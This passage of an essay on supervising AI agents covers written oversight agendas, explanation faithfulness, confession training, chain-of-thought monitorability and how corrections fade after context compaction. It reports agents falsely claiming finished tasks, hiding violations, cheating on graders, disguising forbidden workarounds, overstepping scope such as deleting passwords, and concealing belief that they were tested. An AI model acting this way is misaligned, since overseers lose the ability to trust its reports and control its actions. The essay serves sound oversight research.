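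Kolt also recommends logs, better access for outside auditors, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved. He would make companies liable for harm. He doesn't want agents to serve their users single-mindedly, because what agents do also affects other people.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) address the difficulty of tracing an action to anyone when agents can copy themselves, split up and disappear. They propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. Each of the company's actions would need a digital certificate that leads back to the owners. They expect the threat of liability to influence the company because it would have money and computing power to lose, though Cheong and colleagues think liability can't deter an AI agent.

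## The case for relying on written limits and inspection instead of character

Cheong and colleagues see a drawback in AI agents: someone must write down in advance what an employer would leave to a person's judgement. Baum and colleagues agree that this must be written down, and they design a way of supervising agents around it. In their view, delegating to an agent has the same structure as delegating to a person, in which a supervisor sets the terms, leaves the agent to work and checks the results. But they think an agent lacks the understanding that a manager and an employee build up by working and talking together, so the supervisor has to put it in writing before the agent starts.

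Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which a supervisor puts most of her effort in before and after the agent's work. She can still step in during the work, but on conditions she has set beforehand. They contrast this with reactive oversight, where a supervisor who approves every action loses the time she hoped to save, and one who reviews only overall patterns may not see a harmful one until the damage is done.

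### What they take from older theories

The management writer Peter Drucker held that a manager who delegates a complex task should set goals and limits beforehand and judge performance afterwards, without intervening while the subordinate works. Baum and colleagues keep this sequence but drop Drucker's assumption that the subordinate will learn what the manager cares about through training, professional life and conversation. A manager can ask a clerk whether he understands why a rule matters, and explain again if he doesn't, but she can't rely on this with an AI agent.

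Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervise automated machinery and divided their job into five functions: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result. With an AI agent, teaching means configuring and prompting it. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up because attention drifts and people get used to odd readings, so Baum and colleagues rely mainly on planning, teaching and learning. They also point out that Sheridan's machines had a clear standard of success. By contrast, whether an agent was right to decline a meeting depends on what its supervisor values.

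Advocates of written limits and inspection borrow three tools from economists' principal-agent theory: lists of authorised actions, reporting requirements, and constraints that make deviations detectable. They don't adopt the theory's assumption that the principal and agent have rival interests, or the incentives that go with it.

### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the supervisor's written terms a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content, shown here with examples from the invoice job:

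- Purposes are what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first when two conflict. Paying the right supplier might come before paying on time.
- Authorisation boundaries set out which actions, tools, data and people are off limits. The agent might draft payments but never change a supplier's bank details.
- Considerations are the values, professional commitments and institutional norms that the agent should weigh when no rule settles the case, such as the firm's wish to treat small suppliers fairly.
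- Escalation triggers tell the agent when to hand a decision back, for example because the stakes are high, the case is new or its decisions have started to drift.

A written agenda doesn't constrain anything by itself, but training can make a model responsive to the reasons it gives. Limits built into the agent's software can block certain tools, whatever the model is disposed to do. Outside the agent, a bank can cap payments and a monitoring program can halt the work. Baum and colleagues want all of these used together, so that a supervisor relies partly on the agent's trained dispositions but not on them alone.

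After the agent has worked for a while, the supervisor compares the record of what it did with the agenda. She looks for expectations she hadn't written down, choices the agenda left open, and objections from people affected by the agent's actions. She then revises the agenda, and the agent continues under the new version. She might do a short review at the end of each day and a longer one every few months, when patterns across many jobs are easier to see. This works only if the software lets her write rules with exceptions, keeps records a person can realistically read, and applies her changes promptly without retraining the model.

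### The Secretary Agent

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour.

Suppose the group leader tells the agent to decline low-priority requests that clash with existing commitments. It has a good reason for each refusal, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But journalists and collaborators book early, while students tend to write at short notice, so by the end of the week the agent has turned away mostly students who wanted supervision. The group leader regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would never have chosen this result, yet she might well have approved each refusal if the agent had asked.

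She discovers the problem by reading the week's refusals together. She could then add to the instruction that student supervision outranks interviews, and that the agent should escalate before refusing any student a second time. At the next review, she would check whether students were getting appointments and whether the new rules had crowded out something else she cares about.

Baum and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing the immediate reasons for an action from the more distant plans and commitments behind it. A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way correctly all the way home and still ignore its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the Secretary Agent responded to the calendar but not to the group leader's commitment to her students.

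### Who answers for a failure

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by the stage at which they occur. The examples in the table apply their scheme to the Secretary Agent.

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification: the agenda is incomplete or unsuitable | The group leader never mentions students | The group leader |
| Translation: the software can't turn the agenda into something the agent can use | She writes an exception, but the product stores only simple rules | The provider |
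| Compliance: the agent doesn't follow the agenda | It forwards a manuscript that she marked as confidential | The provider |
| Inspection: nobody properly compares the record with the agenda | She skips the weekly review, or the logs are unreadable | The group leader if she was careless, the provider if the product made inspection impossible |

For Baum and colleagues, answering for a harm means owing the affected people an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. The group leader owes a neglected student an explanation because she took on the role of guarding against such harm and had the chance to take precautions. She owes it even if her agenda was reasonable, she inspected it conscientiously and nobody could have foreseen the problem. She may be able to justify what happened or offer a good excuse. The provider can also owe a full explanation for the same harm, but this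 doesn't reduce what she owes. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation.

This scheme gives the student someone to complain to, but it may be hard to apply. If the agent forwards a confidential manuscript, the group leader needs to know whether her rule reached the model in usable form, and the provider may hold the only records that show this. The scheme also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues don't extend it to shared supervision or to agents that negotiate with one another.

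### Paperwork without control

A firm could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the records without influencing what its agent does. Baum and colleagues call this risk an illusion of control. They admit that their method is open to it, but argue that the method at least makes the illusion easier to detect. An outsider can check whether an agenda gives reasons and whether anyone has read the agent's decisions as a series. The supervisor also remains answerable for harm even if she completed all the paperwork.

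That reply helps after something has gone wrong, or if an outsider is looking. It does less to make a busy supervisor read the records. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes regular time and attention, and they expect it to fail in practice, even with sound software, if an organisation doesn't support the supervisor.

They also don't think current systems meet their conditions. They cite Shapira and colleagues' tests, in which some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses that need anticipatory oversight until the technology can support it. They believe their method is compatible with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant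 to operate largely without people. The EU has also delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### No one can write everything down

The most serious objection comes from research on contracts. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can't normally write a complete contract, one that covers every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons. People can't foresee everything, and it often costs too much to draft terms for what they do foresee. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or prove to a court. Sometimes people leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas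 arrive rotten.

Employees usually fill such gaps without help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a worker paid by the box. Neither arrangement accounts for a vase that later appears in the way. The robot ignores the vase, but the worker walks around it because she expects to be charged for the damage, lose her job or reputation, or feel ashamed if she breaks it. She can predict what others would condemn, and she cares if they do.

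A longer list of rules wouldn't give the robot this ability. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but it may not be if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will have to learn to read a community's norms and assign negative value to breaking them.

Baum and colleagues agree that a complete list is impossible. They ask the supervisor only to write down what she can, in a form she can revise as cases reveal what she missed. They add that her role already supplies many of the terms. A research leader, for example, already has duties to students and must follow her institution's confidentiality rules.

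Revision works best when early mistakes are easy to correct. The group leader can offer a student another appointment, but she can't take back a manuscript once it has been sent. Requiring the agent to escalate unfamiliar cases would help, provided that it recognises them.

A different problem with the appeal to roles is that a research leader's duties can guide the agent only if it knows what they involve. Either she writes them down, or the model has already learned them from its training text, in which case it does share some of people's understanding of the role.

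### How much do models already know?

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that language models predicted social norms better than nearly all the people they were compared with, so a new clerk doesn't necessarily have better general manners than a model.

This knowledge is less reliable across cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 everyday behaviours in 10 situations each. It finds that models make different societies look more alike than they are. A firm's private habits are a harder problem because they may not appear in any training text. So the premise that shared understanding doesn't carry over is too broad for general norms but still reasonable for what one supervisor or workplace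 expects.

Knowing a norm also doesn't ensure that an agent acts on it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earbuds, one each. A thoughtful helper would also switch the sound to mono so that neither person misses half of it. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of tasks. Many partial failures occurred because agents acted without looking up available information, such as a calendar. The paper reports no human results, so the score doesn't show that people would do better. The test also included only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, and the agents couldn't ask questions.

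Clearer written instructions can do much to keep agents within scope. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents maintenance jobs and varied only the wording of the instructions. When the instruction named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time. With vague references such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6 per cent. Even with the target named, 31.4 per cent of the runs in which agents acted went beyond the proper scope, although some of those instructions were still vague in other ways. Agents were also only slightly less likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared system and couldn't be undone. Four of the five set-ups used small models, so the strongest agents may do better.

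The benefit of stating the limit itself is less clear. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent told to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish. On 76 hand-picked tasks, agents overstepped in 0 to 4 per cent of runs if the prompt spelled out what they could touch, and in 16 to 21 per cent if it didn't. Across 500 more varied tasks, the rate was only about three percentage points lower with explicit limits, a difference that could have been due to chance.

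The software around the model mattered more. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which is designed to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average across the models that Qu and colleagues tried in both. The two products differ in other ways, so the confirmation step may not explain the whole gap. Still, a finance manager who wants to stop her agent changing suppliers' bank details has good reason to block the change in the payment software as well as forbid it in the prompt.

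## Does questioning an agent show what it did and why?

Baum and colleagues propose that a supervisor judge an agent by reading the record of its work. Most managers would also ask it questions. If the invoice agent approves a payment that looks odd, the finance manager can type "Why did you approve this?" and get a fluent answer in seconds.

She can find out what the agent did without that answer, because ordinary software can log every file the agent opened and every payment it drafted. The log is also safer to rely on, since some agents in Shapira and colleagues' tests reported finishing work they hadn't finished. But a log doesn't show why the agent passed one supplier's invoice and held back another's. To learn that, she has to ask the agent or find the reasons some other way.

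### How well people explain themselves

People are worse at explaining their own behaviour than they think. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about what causes such behaviour in general, so an onlooker with the same theory could explain it about as well.

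A clerk may give his manager a sincere explanation that is wrong. She can cope with this by pressing him on details, asking again a week later, comparing his account with a colleague's, and noticing if he blushes.

A supervisor can't read an agent's face, and if she questions it in a new session, the model may have only the log and some saved notes to work from. But she can run the same invoice through the agent again with one fact changed, as many times as she likes, which she couldn't do with a clerk because the clerk would remember the first time.

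She might have three kinds of text to examine: an explanation the agent writes afterwards, the chain of thought it wrote while working, and a confession, which is a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Confessions are available only if the developer has trained the model to give them.

### Explanations written afterwards

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds right. Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test for faithfulness indirectly in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

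In their test, a model reads a short description of, say, a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then take another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects. A different model, the predictor, sees the first case and its answer, and guesses what the original model will decide about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare both guesses with what the original model does decide. Their score is

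(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The score is the share of a predictor's error that explanations remove. If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 80 per cent with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 points of error, so the score is one third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

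Mayne and colleagues also asked other models that had given the same answer to explain it. Those explanations helped less than the original model's own, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some knowledge of its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Nisbett and Wilson did not credit their shoppers with such knowledge.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation; for leading models, the rate was around 7 per cent. In one case, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

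A finance manager who questioned an agent about a hundred decisions might therefore get several explanations that would mislead almost anyone, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. The true number could be higher, because Mayne and colleagues studied single yes-or-no judgements about short descriptions, and an agent that has worked for an hour and used dozens of tools has much more to explain. It could also be lower, because they recorded only one answer per case, and a good explanation will look misleading if chance flips the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to judging faithfulness from single runs because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

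Herrewijnen and colleagues are more sceptical of such explanations in general. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no information about how that process went. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with outside models is evidence against the strong form of this claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues' warning about persuasion is better supported, since they cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. They recommend treating an explanation as an argument for a person to assess. The manager can also treat it as a prediction and test it. If the agent writes that it held back an invoice because nobody had signed the delivery note, she can add a signature and see whether the agent approves the invoice.

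Other studies have found errors in models' reports that a supervisor might not think to check for. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four models submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. With every action, each model had to rate its strain from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool described as clearing internal buffers and resetting the model to a neutral state. The tool did nothing to the task, but the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even after an instruction to ignore the wording and report only on progress.

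A faithful report shouldn't improve when nothing else has. Szeider allows that the reports may track some internal state and that the wording of the tools may change that state. People might also feel better after pressing a button marked "relax". The study also concerns reports of a condition, whereas a manager usually wants reasons for a decision. Still, it gives her cause to distrust an agent's reply to "How is it going?", because the reply may depend on the wording of the agent's tools as well as on the work.

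*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examined how models explain their mistakes. Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers on happiness to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 got 23 per cent of its matches right, worse than the third expected from guessing, while stating 88 per cent confidence. When Lee revealed the correct matches and asked what had gone wrong, DeepSeek V4 blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations.

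That diagnosis may well be correct, since the model had probably taken formal writing as a sign of age. But managers tend to think better of a person who explains an error so perceptively. In this study of only three texts, the model that gave the explanation had the worst judgement.

### Confessions

A clerk who has cut corners has reasons to keep quiet about it, and training can create a similar problem in a model. In reinforcement learning, a single reward usually combines correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, so a model may score well by presenting poor work confidently. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately.

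After answering, the model is asked to write a report that lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate grader scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheated on a test, admitting it raises the reward for the report without lowering the reward for the answer. A human manager can also promise not to punish an employee for admitting misconduct, but she can't easily disregard the admission when she decides whom to promote.

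In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model admitted that it hadn't kept to the required lengths.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of its violations that it hid depends on how often it broke its instructions. To take two hypothetical rates, it would have hidden 44 per cent of its violations if it broke its instructions in a tenth of cases, and about 9 per cent if it broke them in half. A supervisor therefore can't judge from the 4.4 per cent figure alone how far to trust a clean report.

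Another OpenAI experiment did track the share of violations that the model confessed. The researchers deliberately used a weak grader, which the model could fool, for both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to cheat on its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a grader. This matters because the grader often doesn't know whether the model complied. The assumption may become less reliable as models get better at inventing consistent stories.

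When confessions failed, the model had usually misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. In the invoice job, a confession might well reveal that the agent skipped the delivery notes to clear a backlog by Friday, but if the agent overlooked a double billing, it would probably report that it had checked everything properly. An honest clerk who missed it would give the same false assurance, so the manager still needs her monthly sample.

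*Split Personality Training* (2026) also warns that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. Its proposed method puts the honest reporter in a removable add-on, which stays switched off while the model does its job. The paper also describes research by Li and colleagues, who found that models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit hidden objectives. If honesty spreads like this, developers may not have to train a model to confess each kind of fault separately.

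OpenAI presents confessions as a small-scale proof of concept that exposes misbehaviour but doesn't prevent it. Confessions worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought before its answer. This ability has since become more useful, because models now write down less of their reasoning.

### The chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, whereas a clerk explains his decision afterwards, knowing his manager will hear the explanation. Models have generally needed to write this text to solve hard problems, so it can contain things that a tidy explanation would leave out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from competing AI companies, universities and a government institute.

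*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, if it had been running at the time.

However, the text is a poor guide if it doesn't match the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this can happen and a test for each.

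- The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words themselves don't reflect it. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer changes as it should.
- The wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. If performance drops when researchers paraphrase the text, the exact words were doing some hidden work.

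Correcting an agent's stated reasoning, as a manager would correct a clerk's, can also make it less reliable as evidence of why the agent acted. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise bad intentions in the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave them out while behaving just as before.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) tests how much a reader can learn about what a model did. One model does a task, and another, the monitor, answers a question about the first model's behaviour. In some tests, the researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the first model's answer. In others, they choose problems with few valid solutions and ask which steps the model took, or ask about something they can check independently, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of true cases that the monitor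 catches multiplied by the share of false ones that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the false cases.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read an agent's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions. They also warned that this advantage might not last if training changes or models keep growing.

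### Why the chain of thought is becoming less useful

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Guan and colleagues' tests. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that read everything both did worse with Astra for most lengths of text. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra, though OpenAI doesn't regard all of these gains as real improvements.

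Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly empty, so the evidence a monitor needs is often missing. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap closed in several tests, particularly for longer texts. Astra can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. Similarly, an experienced clerk may work out a discount in his head where a trainee would do it on paper, which leaves their manager less to check even though the clerk has nothing to hide.

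Length doesn't explain all of it. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers. Even in long chains of thought, Astra gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion, much as the shoppers praised the stockings without mentioning where they lay. In its final answers, though, Astra acknowledged the influence more often than Sol had. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. This makes Astra's reasoning harder to judge, though OpenAI doesn't take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

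Other developers report similar difficulties. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as finding Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, although its chain of thought remained readable and informative. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But Davies and Bearman also note that Anthropic's internal audits find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. Because each company measures these things differently, nobody can yet say whose models are easiest to monitor.

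A model that is harder to read may still behave better. OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed to respect restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI's monitor raised those flags, so part of the difference could come from misbehaviour that it missed. This is more of a worry for subtle faults, such as deliberately poor work, than for acts such as deleting someone's data, which show up in the record of actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade them.

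The argument has continued despite these caveats. In a public exchange after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who helped write the 2025 position paper, said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). OpenAI accepts that, if future models decline as much, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept further decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

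The finance manager may never see the original chain of thought. Davies and Bearman explain that developers may withhold it because competitors could train models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators and governments, which would help her only indirectly. In practice, reading the chain of thought is most useful for the developer's own monitoring system.

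### Reading a model's internal activity

If models write less of their reasoning down, developers could try to read it from their activations, the long lists of numbers a model works with between taking in words and producing them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in a human brain, which also encodes thoughts in a form that is hard to decode.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation's numbers from that description alone. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, so a description that leaves out too much earns a low reward.

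With this method, the supervisor doesn't ask the agent for its account, so the agent can't choose what to include. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed times when the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A manager would want to know the same about a clerk, because people take more care when they expect an audit. The researchers checked such findings by other means. They also gave the tool to automated investigators looking for the fault in a deliberately misaligned model, and these did better than investigators without it.

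But the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the other copy, not directly for being true. The descriptions did become more informative as training continued, but the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that they can contain false claims and that they vary with the part of the network examined. It recommends looking for repeated themes and confirming them independently before acting on them. It also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking activations, since the model might learn to satisfy the reader. Developers face the same danger with the chain of thought.

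In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that concern that models' outputs and written reasoning may reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Over the previous year, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work to research likely to help safety immediately or within about 18 months.

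A firm that rents its agent can't inspect activations because it has no access to the model's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released versions of their tool for some open models, which a company can run on its own computers, but few finance departments have anyone who could use the tool.

### Conversation or inspection?

The evidence favours relying on written limits and inspection, as Baum and colleagues do. An agent's explanation is useful, but a supervisor can't tell from reading it whether it is misleading. To find out, she has to check the record or rerun the case. In principle, she could learn more from the agent's chain of thought, but she often can't see it, and it is becoming less informative in some of the most capable models.

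Cheong and colleagues doubted that AI agents could reliably tell their principals how they reached a decision. They were right to doubt the reliability, but Mayne and colleagues' results show that models' explanations can give an observer some real information about their decisions. Confessions suggest that developers can train models to disclose more. Nisbett and Wilson found that people also give incomplete accounts of their decisions.

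Weidmann and colleagues' experiment partly supports the view that managers can question agents as they question staff. The better leaders asked more questions, but they were asking for clues, and it is easier to pass on a clue accurately than to explain accurately why you made a decision.

A direct comparison of conversation with inspection would help most. Researchers could give AI agents and human clerks the same long batch of invoices, and plant influences whose effects they can measure, such as a friendly note from a supplier in half the files. Some supervisors would see only the records of the work, while others could also ask questions, and both groups would have the same amount of time. Running the agents several times on each invoice would separate real influences from chance, which is needed to meet Herrewijnen and colleagues' objection.

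If questioning helped supervisors find as many extra influences with agents as with clerks, that would support Mollick's advice on this point. If it helped only with clerks, a manager would do better to spend the time on records. Supervisors who could question the agents might also find fewer problems than those who couldn't, because they dropped a correct suspicion after hearing a fluent explanation.

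## Does an agent learn from correction?

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier twice for one delivery because the supplier billed it under two invoice numbers. The finance manager explains the mistake, and the agent apologises and restates the rule correctly. A month later it again pays twice for one delivery billed this way. A clerk might also repeat the mistake, but probably for different reasons.

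Correcting people is less reliable than managers tend to assume. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects of telling people how they had done at a task. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average worker above about 66 per cent of those who got none. But in more than a third of cases it made performance worse. Kluger and DeNisi found no average difference between the effects of telling people they had succeeded and telling them they had failed.

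One theory is that feedback helps less when it turns a person's attention from the task to himself. A clerk who feels humiliated by a correction may slow down or start holding up valid invoices. But he will nearly always remember the conversation, and a manager can't assume that an AI agent will.

### Where a correction is kept

A correction can go into the current conversation, stored notes, the standing instructions or the model's weights.

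| Place | Who can make it | How long it lasts | Which copies it reaches | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Anyone who can instruct the agent | Until the session ends or a summary omits it | This session only | Gone, unless somebody saved it |
| Stored notes | The manager, or the agent through its memory software | Until somebody edits or deletes it | Any session that loads the notes | The text remains, but the new model may follow it differently |
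| Standing instructions | The manager for her own, the software company for the rest | Until somebody rewrites it | Every agent with the same instructions | The text remains, but the new model may follow it differently |
| Weights | The developer, or a firm that runs an open model | As long as that version is in use | Every copy of that version | The developer has to build it into the new version |

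When the agent pays the second double billing, the manager first needs to find out what happened to her correction. If she only typed it into the earlier session, the agent didn't have it in the new one. If the software saved only a note that one supplier had double-billed in March, the agent had no rule for other suppliers. Or the model may have had the rule in its context and failed to apply it.

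Records of real work suggest that problems recur. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. If a developer had to correct the agent in one session, the chance of a correction in the next session on the same project was 51.9 per cent, compared with 33.6 per cent if the first session had no correction. This doesn't prove that the first correction failed to last, because some projects are harder than others. But each of the seven kinds of problem they identified was also more likely than chance to be followed by the same kind.

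### Corrections that disappear during a job

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81 per cent of them. Summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can work out from the files on disk what it was building, but not what it was told not to do. The manager's corrections,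 such as "don't pay without a delivery note", are mostly of the kinds that summaries drop most often.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context is compacted into a summary. Seven models received a rule, worked for a while and then got a request that broke it. None carried out the request while the rule was still in context. After one compaction, they carried it out in 30 per cent of runs. The rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38 per cent when it didn't. For a rule against purchases above $100, violations rose by 43 percentage points.

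Chen also compared rules peculiar to one organisation with general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules but only 6 for the norms, which models often follow without being told. So an agent most easily loses the rules that a manager has to teach it. Chen kept the summaries short, in line with the usual advice to developers. Raising the limit from 15 to 300 words cut violations from 28 to 7 per cent. A simple remedy is to put the rule in the part of the standing instructions that the software never summarises. When Chen did this, compaction caused no increase in violations.

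Prohibitions can also weaken when the conversation has not been summarized. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that in three of four models, a ban on bullet points lost its effect as the conversation grew, while the models almost always followed an instruction to begin each reply with a status line. A manager who saw the status line every time might wrongly conclude that the agent was still following all her instructions.

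Newer software may reduce these losses. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model can keep notes during long coding jobs and search the earlier text for requirements missing from its notes. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier models sometimes took a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints, which means a new correction could displace an earlier one.

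### Corrections that stay on file

Saving a correction doesn't ensure that the agent applies it. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) corrected an agent while it worked on one company and then tested it on another, across 71 scenarios. Without memory, the agent met 10 per cent of the requirements. Two products that mainly store facts raised this to 12 and 15 per cent. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's own system, which turns each correction into a direct rule and inserts it at the step where it applies, reached 95 per cent.

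The same researchers designed both the test and the winning system, and the rival products might do better with different settings. Another result is less open to that objection. On 54 of the scenarios, the agent scored only 69 per cent even though it could still see the original conversation. Part of the shortfall came from lessons nobody had put into words, such as a pattern in which tools kept failing.

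Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, studied the same gap using one developer's record of real corrections. They gave six models 19 coding tasks and checked 29 of the developer's preferences, with these average results:

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory tool that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in its instructions | 55.0% |
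| Relevant rules, plus a check of its work against them | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then finished the job without following it. People do this too, which is why firms give experienced staff checklists. The manager would do better to have software compare each new invoice with past deliveries than to remind the agent about double billing again.

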